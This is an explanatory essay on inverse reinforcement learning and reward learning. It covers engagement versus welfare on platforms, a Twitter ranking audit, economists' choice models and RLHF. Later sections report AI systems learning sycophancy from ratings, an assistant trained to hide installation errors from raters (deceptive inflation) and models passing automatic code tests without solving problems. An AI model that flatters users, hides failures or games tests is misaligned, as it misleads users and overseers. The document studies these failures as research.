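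In one small grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which it covered on arrival. The reward network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the output rose to almost 1. After they added a second goal, the output stayed near 0 even when the agent reached the first.

That rule is clearly wrong, yet in an environment with two goals, a policy trained on it did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal now earned a reward of about 0 and everything else earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly if some object in the grid could make the goals disappear. An engineer can find errors by inspecting a learned reward this way, but can't tell whether they will matter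 to a new policy.

In the video game Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, so the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the score of the policy trained on it fell only from 712 to 540. The score of the policy trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop is weak evidence that the learned reward's reliance on the display did harm.

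The gap between 712 and 1,746, with the display in place, is the larger one. Breakout had a similar gap, between 141.9 and 360.3. Ambiguity cannot explain either gap, because the networks' data included the true reward for every step. The expert's play may have covered too few of the situations a beginner meets, or small errors in the learned reward may have disrupted training.

### How many of these failures do the theorems describe?

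These experiments contain 13 failures of a new policy, counting each task once except HalfCheetah, which counts twice (once with few comparisons and once with many). Three of the failures are cases of ambiguity: Fu and colleagues' random environments, maze and damaged robot. In all three, the dynamics changed between learning the reward and using it. In the other ten, the dynamics stayed the same, and the evidence points to thin coverage, missing information or poor optimisation, sometimes to more than one of these.

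The theorems predict this division. By Skalse and Abate's result, observing a Boltzmann-rational agent leaves no harmful ambiguity about its reward in the environment where it was observed. Comparisons between clips can reveal more, because potential shaping changes a clip's total reward according to where the clip starts and ends, so enough varied comparisons would expose it. If retraining fails in the original environment, the cause must be something the identifiability theorems rule out by assumption.

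Researchers chose these tasks to study particular problems, and Fu and colleagues chose theirs to study ambiguity, so three out of 13 is not an estimate of how often ambiguity causes failures in practice. Fu and colleagues' result has held up at least in simulation, since rewards learned in a single environment also transferred badly in Villin and colleagues' 2026 tests.

None of the 13 failures came from a wrong behavioural model, but the experiments were very unlikely to reveal one. Every expert and judge was a computer program whose choices followed, or nearly followed, the researchers' formula.

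## Where do people's choices come close to the worst case?

Unlike those simulated experts, people procrastinate, forget passwords and stay up too late watching videos. Much of the interest in IRL comes from the hope of learning what people want from existing records, such as purchases, clicks and job histories. The people in these records weren't given a task to perform, which makes mistakes in the inferred reward harder to spot. An engineer can see that a pilot has flown a bad loop, but there is no agreed standard for a good evening online, so an error can persist unnoticed.

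### What everyday records leave out

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer needs to know what a person could have done, what she knew and what she was working towards. Everyday records often omit all of this. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. He may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting her passwords likes resetting them.

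Companies also tend to have short records of many people, not long records of one person. Suppose a traffic survey finds that 60% of commuters took the motorway one morning. Each commuter might be nearly indifferent and take it three days in five. With β = 1, that implies a preference for the motorway worth 0.4 minutes, and a toll worth one minute would cut its share to 36%. Or 60% might always take the motorway and 40% never, with everyone preferring their usual route by the equivalent of ten minutes, and the toll would change almost nothing. Following the same drivers for a few weeks would show which is true, but surveying different drivers each morning would not. Facebook and Google do have long records of individuals, but only of what they do online. Their logs might show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she was preparing for.

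Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. An observer who assumes that she is rational apart from random mistakes becomes very confident after six days that finishing isn't worth the effort to her. When she finishes, his estimate returns to roughly where it started, because he now treats her whole record as noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes so confident. A machine that made the first observer's assumption could act on its mistaken estimate before the deadline, when the error is corrected.

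Checking predictions may not expose such errors. Someone might do dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. One observer thinks she enjoys dull work and gives it a 99% chance each day. He is wrong only on the last day, and assigns her whole record a probability of 0.37%. Another observer understands her goal but is less sure how she will pursue it, and predicts each day's action with 94% confidence. He assigns the record a probability of 0.21%, so the wrong theory fits better. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first observer would expect her to ignore it.

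Better predictions would not solve every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would carry on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of imagined situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, because they know about addiction. This is an everyday example of the no-free-lunch theorem, since an observer needs a normative assumption to decide whether Bob values smoking. One possible assumption is that people's choices reflect their values better after they have taken time to think, asked experts or tried the options.

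### When engagement rises and welfare falls

A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may still hope that the host won't refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of an online platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self gets an average value of v from each post or video until she has had enough. After each item, she wants another with probability q. Her time has other uses, worth W per item. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whether or not she has had enough. Once she has, she stays only as long as the impulse lasts, and loses W on every further item. The expected length and net value of a visit are

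items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the considered self foresees this and never opens the app. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more compulsive, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Strength of impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
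| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she has quit) | 0 |

Engagement rises steadily while welfare falls, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the content that maximises engagement leaves her no better off than if she had never visited. But longer visits can also mean that the user is better off. If better content raised q from 0.8 to 0.89 and there were no impulse, visits would again average nine items, but their net value would be 9 instead of 1.

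The full distribution of visit lengths doesn't resolve this, because p and q affect it in exactly the same way. With v = 4, changing q from 0.8 to 0.5 and p from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the distribution the same, with an average of six items per visit, but lowers the net value from 14 to 2. So even with unlimited data on visit lengths, the platform couldn't tell a satisfied user from one who can hardly stop.

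Boltzmann rationality is a fairly safe assumption when the best action in every state is also the most frequent one. The model can also violate this condition. A user who has had enough would do better to leave, but she continues with probability p, so she stays more often than she leaves if p is above one half. If p is lower, the condition holds, but the platform still can't see when she has had enough.

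Compulsive content is not always bad for the user. If each item's value rises with p as 2 + 0.8p, her welfare is highest at p = 0.5, where visits last six items and are worth 6. Up to that point, engagement is a reasonable guide to her welfare. But a platform that maximises engagement will continue to p = 0.9, where visits last almost 14 items and are worth nothing to her.

An experiment could separate the two selves. Kleinberg and colleagues' model covers design choices such as autoplay and enforced breaks. If a pause after every item gave the user time to think and removed the impulse, visits would fall from six items to five when q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, but to two when q is 0.5 and p is 0.8. The platform would learn which kind of user it has, provided that the pause affects only the impulse and doesn't annoy her.

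All of this depends on treating the considered self's preferences as the real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly do. They also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results are consistent with their model, but they don't show how often engagement and welfare diverge, or on which content.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

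*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The algorithm relies on the same assumption as IRL, that people's actions reveal what they want, but it isn't strictly IRL because it doesn't infer a reward function.

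The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each user and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

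The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent tweets, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations.

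Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Users could answer yes, indifferent or no. If these answers are scored as 1, 0 and −1, their standard deviation can't be above 1, so the drop is equivalent to at most nine in every hundred answers changing from yes to no. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

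By users' own account, the algorithm did worse on political tweets than showing them the latest posts would have. The error was in the same direction as in the theorems' worst cases, although the loss on each tweet was modest. A likely explanation is that people often stop to read or answer an insult they would rather not have seen. In that case, the best action is no longer the most frequent one, and more data on what people read would only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong choice. But the audit can't rule out other causes, such as poor predictions of what each user would engage with.

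Counting this as an error also assumes that survey answers are better evidence than clicks of what people want. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired people, and some participants may have given the answers that sounded most respectable. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

Next, the researchers ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the survey answers and kept the top ten. This selection necessarily gave people more of what they said they wanted, so its side effects are more informative. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not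 differ significantly between the two selections.

A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility to opponents without showing people more from their own side. The surveys therefore corrected one error, but the researchers also had to judge what makes a good timeline. All these rankings used about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

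This evidence dates from before Twitter became X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reuses the same data to study which accounts the ranking made more visible, so it isn't an independent check. Any lasting effects are also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' political hostility over two weeks to three months.

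### Fixing one payoff in advance

Economists face the ambiguity of rewards when they predict how people would respond to a new policy. For repeated decisions, they often use dynamic discrete choice models. Kang proved that the standard version of these models is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example of why economists want to know preferences and not just behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there is little record of what Danes would buy under a lower tax. Researchers inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then simulated alternative tax policies. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

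Such predictions require assumptions that the data can't supply. John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, a founding work in this field, modelled a maintenance manager who repeatedly chose between running an engine and replacing it. In a toy version where engines are either new or old, two numbers describe his behaviour: the probability that he replaces a new engine and the probability that he replaces an old one. The model has nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to a new engine, and the discount factor.

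Economists usually assume that the manager's beliefs match the real probabilities, which removes four unknowns, and fix the discount factor, which removes another. They then fix the payoff of one action in each state, leaving two unknowns for two numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that Rust's model did this in the most common way, by setting the payoff of a reference action to zero. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known payoff "far from innocuous". If the assumed payoff is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the manager's behaviour perfectly.

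### One prediction that survives and one that does not

In this invented example, an engine is new for one year of running and old from then on. Replacing it takes the bus off the road for a year, and the bus then returns with a new engine. In thousands of dollars, an old engine costs 2 more to run each year than a new one, and a replacement costs 10, but the manager gets 2 back by reselling an engine that is still new. With γ = 0.9, an economist who sets the payoff of replacement to zero in both states will infer the rewards in the second row.

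| | Run a new engine | Run an old engine | Replace a new engine | Replace an old engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0 | −2 | −8 | −10 |
| Inferred, with replacement set to zero | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ only by potential shaping, with potentials of −80 for a new engine and −82 for an old one, so they predict the same behaviour. With β = 0.5, the manager replaces 4.3% of engines a year whether they are new or old, because a new engine's resale value exactly offsets an old engine's higher running cost. The economist, who ignored resale, concludes that the manager doesn't mind running old engines.

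Suppose the city now offers a subsidy of 3 for each replacement. This adds 3 to the last two columns of both rows, so the rows still differ only by the same shaping. Under either row, the manager will replace 16.8% of engines a year, so the economist predicts the replacement rate correctly despite having misread the manager's preferences.

Suppose instead that a manufacturer introduces engines that never wear out. Under the inferred rewards, running an old engine is as good as running a new one, so durability has no value and the replacement rate stays at 4.3%. Under the true payoffs, the manager would replace about 45% of old engines a year. The potentials cancelled earlier only because a year of use turned a new engine into an old one.

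This is the transfer problem again, because the shaping in the economist's rewards depends on the old dynamics. In a real case nobody observes the true payoffs, so the error would show up only when a forecast failed after the new engines arrived. The economist could have avoided the error by looking up resale prices and setting the replacement payoffs to −8 and −10.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a general proof that comparisons between policies don't depend on which payoff the researcher fixes, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add a way to calculate confidence intervals for such comparisons and for predictions about what happens when some options are withdrawn. These guarantees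 require the agent to follow the assumed model of choice, and that assumption is harder to defend for someone scrolling through videos than for a maintenance manager.

When a prediction does depend on the fixed payoff, outcome data can replace a guess at it. Hospital records, for example, might show how patients fared under standard care, which would fix the average reward in each state. In the 2025 paper's test, which had 20 possible actions, adding a separate sample of outcomes recovered the reward better than methods that used choices alone. This works only if the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker cares about. If a doctor also wants to spare her patients pain, survival figures measure only part of her reward.

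Sometimes one action's payoff has a natural value to fix. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction one episode at a time. The researchers set the payoff of giving up on a story to zero, which seems reasonable because giving up ends the story. They then inferred how much readers valued each episode, and predicted that charging for the most gripping episodes while leaving weaker ones free would increase revenue. But their model treats an episode that people can't put down as one that they value. This would be a serious problem for judging whether the readers are better off, though it hardly matters for predicting sales.

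### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

Assuming that people's beliefs match the facts can also hide their mistakes. An economist who assumes that the commuter on the slower motorway knows both travel times must conclude that she likes motorways.

When researchers know what someone wants, they can use the person's choices to infer beliefs instead of rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how players thought each serve direction affected their chances of winning. On this reading, a player who keeps choosing a poor direction is misjudging her chances, not showing a preference for that side of the court.

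This works because the rules of tennis define winning. There is no such definition of a good commute, but an observer could ask the commuter how long she thinks each road takes, which would at least separate a liking for motorways from a mistake about travel time.

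## Do the same limits appear in training on human judgements?

Engineers can ask people to judge examples instead of interpreting their everyday behaviour. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT rely heavily on these judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person called a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

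A rater's choice is also behaviour, so learning from it requires a behavioural model. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality with two options, which McKinney and colleagues used for clips. It is known here as the Bradley–Terry formula, where r is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters pick A over B 75% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(75/25), or about 1.1. As with DriveIRL's plans, adding a constant to every score for the same question doesn't change the probabilities of the choices.

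### What can comparisons reveal?

Comparisons can settle questions that the commuter's choice of road leaves open. Her record is equally consistent with penalties of 20 for a clear motorway and 60 for a jam, and with penalties of 35 and 0. If she watches recordings of a clear morning and a jammed one and says she would rather have had the clear one, she gives direct evidence against the second pair.

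*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of the reward such comparisons can determine. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational rater with a known β compares clips of every length, down to single steps, an unlimited number of times. Her choices then determine the reward for every possible step, but not for impossible ones. They would reveal any potential shaping or shift of reward between possible outcomes, so the learned reward would still be right after roadworks made jams more common. If she compares only whole journeys from the start, some potential shaping goes undetected, but it changes every journey's total reward by the same amount.

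These results depend on the commuter making mistakes at a known rate. A rater who never errs reveals only an order. The commuter would rank a clear motorway first (a penalty of 20.9 with the walk), then the back road (30), then a jam (60.9). The order would be the same if the penalty for a jam were 70, but the motorway would then average 30.7 and the back road would be the better choice. In principle, an observer could work out how much worse the jam is from how often she wrongly prefers it to the back road. At β = 0.5, that would happen about once in five million comparisons, so a real study would reveal only the order. Asking her about gambles would help, such as whether she prefers the back road to a motorway with a 20% chance of a jam. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between gambles reveal the reward up to its scale and harmless shaping, even if she makes no mistakes.

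Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't detect a constant added to the reward for every step, because it raises both totals equally and leaves the rater's choices unchanged. But the constant can change how long the best policy makes a task last, as with Konstantinidis and colleagues' simulated cars. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine that loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 higher at every step, the machine does best by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by including comparisons with an empty clip, though it would be odd to show one to a rater.

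Knox and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's whole answer usually counts as a single step, so comparisons carry no information about the discount factor. That doesn't matter if each answer stands alone, but a developer who wants a chatbot to plan over a whole conversation has to choose a discount factor without help from the comparisons.

### What do raters judge?

The formula assumes that a rater judges each clip by its total reward, apart from random mistakes. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge something else. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. A rater who went by totals would prefer the first clip because it contains no penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

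They propose that raters judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, this regret is

regret(clip) = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V(s) is the total that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash 100. The first car starts in safety, loses nothing during the clip and ends where a crash is unavoidable, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The choice formula stays the same, with regret in place of total reward and its sign reversed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine which policies are best, even if raters make no mistakes and the discount factor is unknown.

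To find out which model fits people better, the researchers taught online workers to play a delivery game with known payoffs and asked them to compare short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57% (a geometric average), compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for a coin toss. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did.

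So the less accurate behavioural model needed more data but didn't ruin the result. However, Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model, and without them that model did worse than a random policy. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder outside a simple game.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, considers a learner that assumes raters judge behaviour by its total reward when they actually judge it by regret. The learner then treats the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse each step is than the best available one, as the reward. If outcomes are certain, the two differ only by potential shaping, with V as the potential. The mistake is then harmless in the original environment but can prevent the learned reward from transferring to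 others, as hidden shaping did in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

### How does a rating bias become a value?

Suppose that whenever one answer flatters the user and the other doesn't, raters pick the flattering one 60% of the time, regardless of quality. The best-fitting score for the flattering answer is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

More data makes the learner more confident in this result. If it starts with even odds on whether raters value flattery by 0.41 or dislike it by the same amount, and 60 of 100 comparisons go to the flattering answer, the odds become about 3,300 to 1, as in the earlier example of 100 independent decisions. After 120 of 200, they are about 11 million to 1. The reward model predicts the raters' choices correctly, but if their taste for flattery is a mistake, the model is wrong about what makes an answer good. The comparisons can't show whether that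 taste is a mistake, since some people may really value a warm answer. The developer has to supply that judgement, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

Training can turn a mild bias into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why chatbots often agree with users' false beliefs more after training on human preferences. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise its score minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy is then

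new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where a weaker penalty means a larger k. If the chatbot flattered users half the time before training, it will do so 60% of the time at k = 1, 88% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10.

Real raters also care about accuracy. If they pick the accurate one of two equally agreeable answers 80% of the time, accuracy is worth 1.39. Correcting a user's false belief then scores 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 more than agreeing with it, so training makes the chatbot less sycophantic. But on a hard question, raters might pick the accurate answer only 55% of the time. Accuracy is then worth 0.20, less than the 0.41 for agreement, so training pushes the chatbot towards the user's error.

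Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' choices and k is small, whether training favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement to correction. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of ten pairs of answers, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so training favours correction although agreement wins more often overall. When k is large, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make training favour agreement instead.

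Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set produced more sycophancy, while on the rest it produced less.

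Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause matters most when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Better-informed raters would share fewer misconceptions, but they might still favour agreement out of kindness. Developers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, because the model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

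### Whose bias is it?

A reward model can also have biases that its raters don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, vaguer or more flattering while changing as little else as possible. They compared the preferences of four reward models and three commercial language models with the majority view of three people on each pair of answers. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time.

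The reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness. The raters in the test didn't share the models' preferences on those two features, so a rating bias that the models learned as a value can't explain the disagreements. They look more like the result of accidental correlations, such as those that misled Tien and colleagues' robots. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, but they may have liked something else about those answers.

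People in this study chose the flattering version only about half the time, which is evidence against a general preference for flattery. But the flattery was sometimes blatant, such as praise for the user's "insightful question", and raters may respond differently to subtle agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

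Reward models differ greatly in how much a user's opinion affects their judgements. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), five reward models stopped giving a correct judgement between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time after the user suggested a wrong answer, depending on the model and the test. Removing the part of each model's internal representation that distinguished agreement from disagreement lowered this rate in 17 of 20 cases, but in one case raised it from 75.6% to 88.7%.

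Correcting a bias can also remove something people want. Raters tend to choose longer answers, partly because some questions need them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters wanted the longer answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

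A rater with no bias towards flattery can still mislead a learner if she can't see what the machine did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of a ChatGPT user who rates an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. They model a rater who is Boltzmann-rational given what she believes happened, while the learner assumes she saw everything. The learner therefore infers how good the behaviour looks to her, which can differ from how good it is.

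In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that installation works half the time. Success is worth 3, a failure with an error message is worth −1, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −2 because it is harder to repair. On average, showing errors is worth 1 and hiding them is worth 0.5. When the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software. Not trying is worth 0. If she thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability p, the log looks worth −2p to her, and a policy of hiding errors looks worth 1.5 − p on average. So if p is below 0.5, hiding errors looks better than showing them, and training teaches the assistant to hide them.

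Lang and colleagues study cases where events fully determine what the rater sees. They prove that if training on her ratings produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and no truly best policy looks best to her, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the trained policy's results by more than the best policy's, and the trained policy looks better to her overall. In overjustification, the trained policy achieves less real value, and the rater underestimates it by less. Neither definition requires intent. An example of overjustification is an assistant that prints a long log the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would take a short one as a sign that it had installed nothing.

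A learner that is given the rater's beliefs can sometimes avoid these failures. It can recover the true totals up to a constant unless some possible change to the rewards averages zero, under her beliefs, for each observation she might make. The installation example has such a change, because a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If she believes that 10% of the successes she sees involve this setting, values of 12 for success with it and 2 for success without it average 3, as the true values do. An assistant trained on those values would hide errors, and more ratings couldn't correct it. The change in values resembles S'-redistribution, but it moves reward between events the rater can't tell apart.

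In four tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. The learner failed the other test because of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of its three successes to luck because ambiguity remained there too. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals. Hong and colleagues similarly had to rule out ambiguity to obtain their bound on errors in the behavioural model. In practice, a developer would have to know what each rater believes about everything that rater can't see, which would be difficult.

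### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

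A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose flattery scores −0.3 on the primary signal and +0.4 on user ratings. With weights of 70% and 30%, its overall score is −0.09, so training discourages it. With equal weights, its score is +0.05, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how changes that look harmless individually could together cause training to encourage flattery.

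OpenAI's trial with a small number of users went well. But such trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a user who enjoyed flattery would have counted in the update's favour in both training and the trial. Other tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

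A misread bias in the ratings is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but how much it contributed is unknown. OpenAI presents its account as an early assessment and lists other changes that may have contributed, including fresher data and the use of memory from past conversations. Neither of the company's accounts reports results for the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On that reading, the ratings may have accurately reflected how users felt at the time, and the error was to treat them as evidence of what served users well over a longer period. Kleinberg and colleagues described the same error for platforms that maximise engagement.

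### Automatic graders

Some failures of language models look similar but involve no inference about people. If a developer rewards a model for code that passes automatic tests, the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. The reward is badly specified, but nobody inferred it from human behaviour, so theorems about IRL don't apply. Shapira and colleagues similarly treat a bias in a reward that directly checks correctness as a specification failure, and a bias in a reward learned from raters as a reflection of the raters' preferences.

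When answers grow longer during training, the increase alone may not identify the cause. It can happen because raters like long answers, but *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers also grew longer under training with a scoring checklist. Checklist items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them.

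Language models that act as judges fall in between, since they have learned from human writing and often from human ratings. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting the replacement of human raters with explicit rules or models, to avoid inheriting human biases. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the three commercial models chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but replacing human raters doesn't by itself remove the bias.

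### Applying IRL to language models

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models directly. Ordinary training on example text is a form of behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) instead extract a reward from the examples and train the model on whole sequences. They suggest these rewards could help combine learning from examples with learning from preferences.

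Other papers treat a trained chatbot as the demonstrator and try to recover the reward behind its behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposes doing this with a maximum-margin method like Ng and Russell's. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) argues that earlier work of this kind did not resolve the ambiguity of the reward. Its method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, then tests the inferred objective by using it to train a model.

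This should be easier than inferring a person's values, because the auditor knows roughly how reward became behaviour. With access to the chatbot from before and after training, an auditor could reverse Shapira and colleagues' formula:

score = (1/k) × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each question

In the flattery example with k = 5, flattering answers rose from 50% to 88% and frank ones fell from 50% to 12%. The formula gives a score difference of about 0.4, close to the 0.41 that training used. If the auditor doesn't know k, the inferred scores are wrong only in scale. Real training only approximates the formula, so the recovered scores would be less exact. They would also be the reward model's scores, including any bias in the ratings, so the auditor would need other evidence to tell whether users are better off with the flattery.
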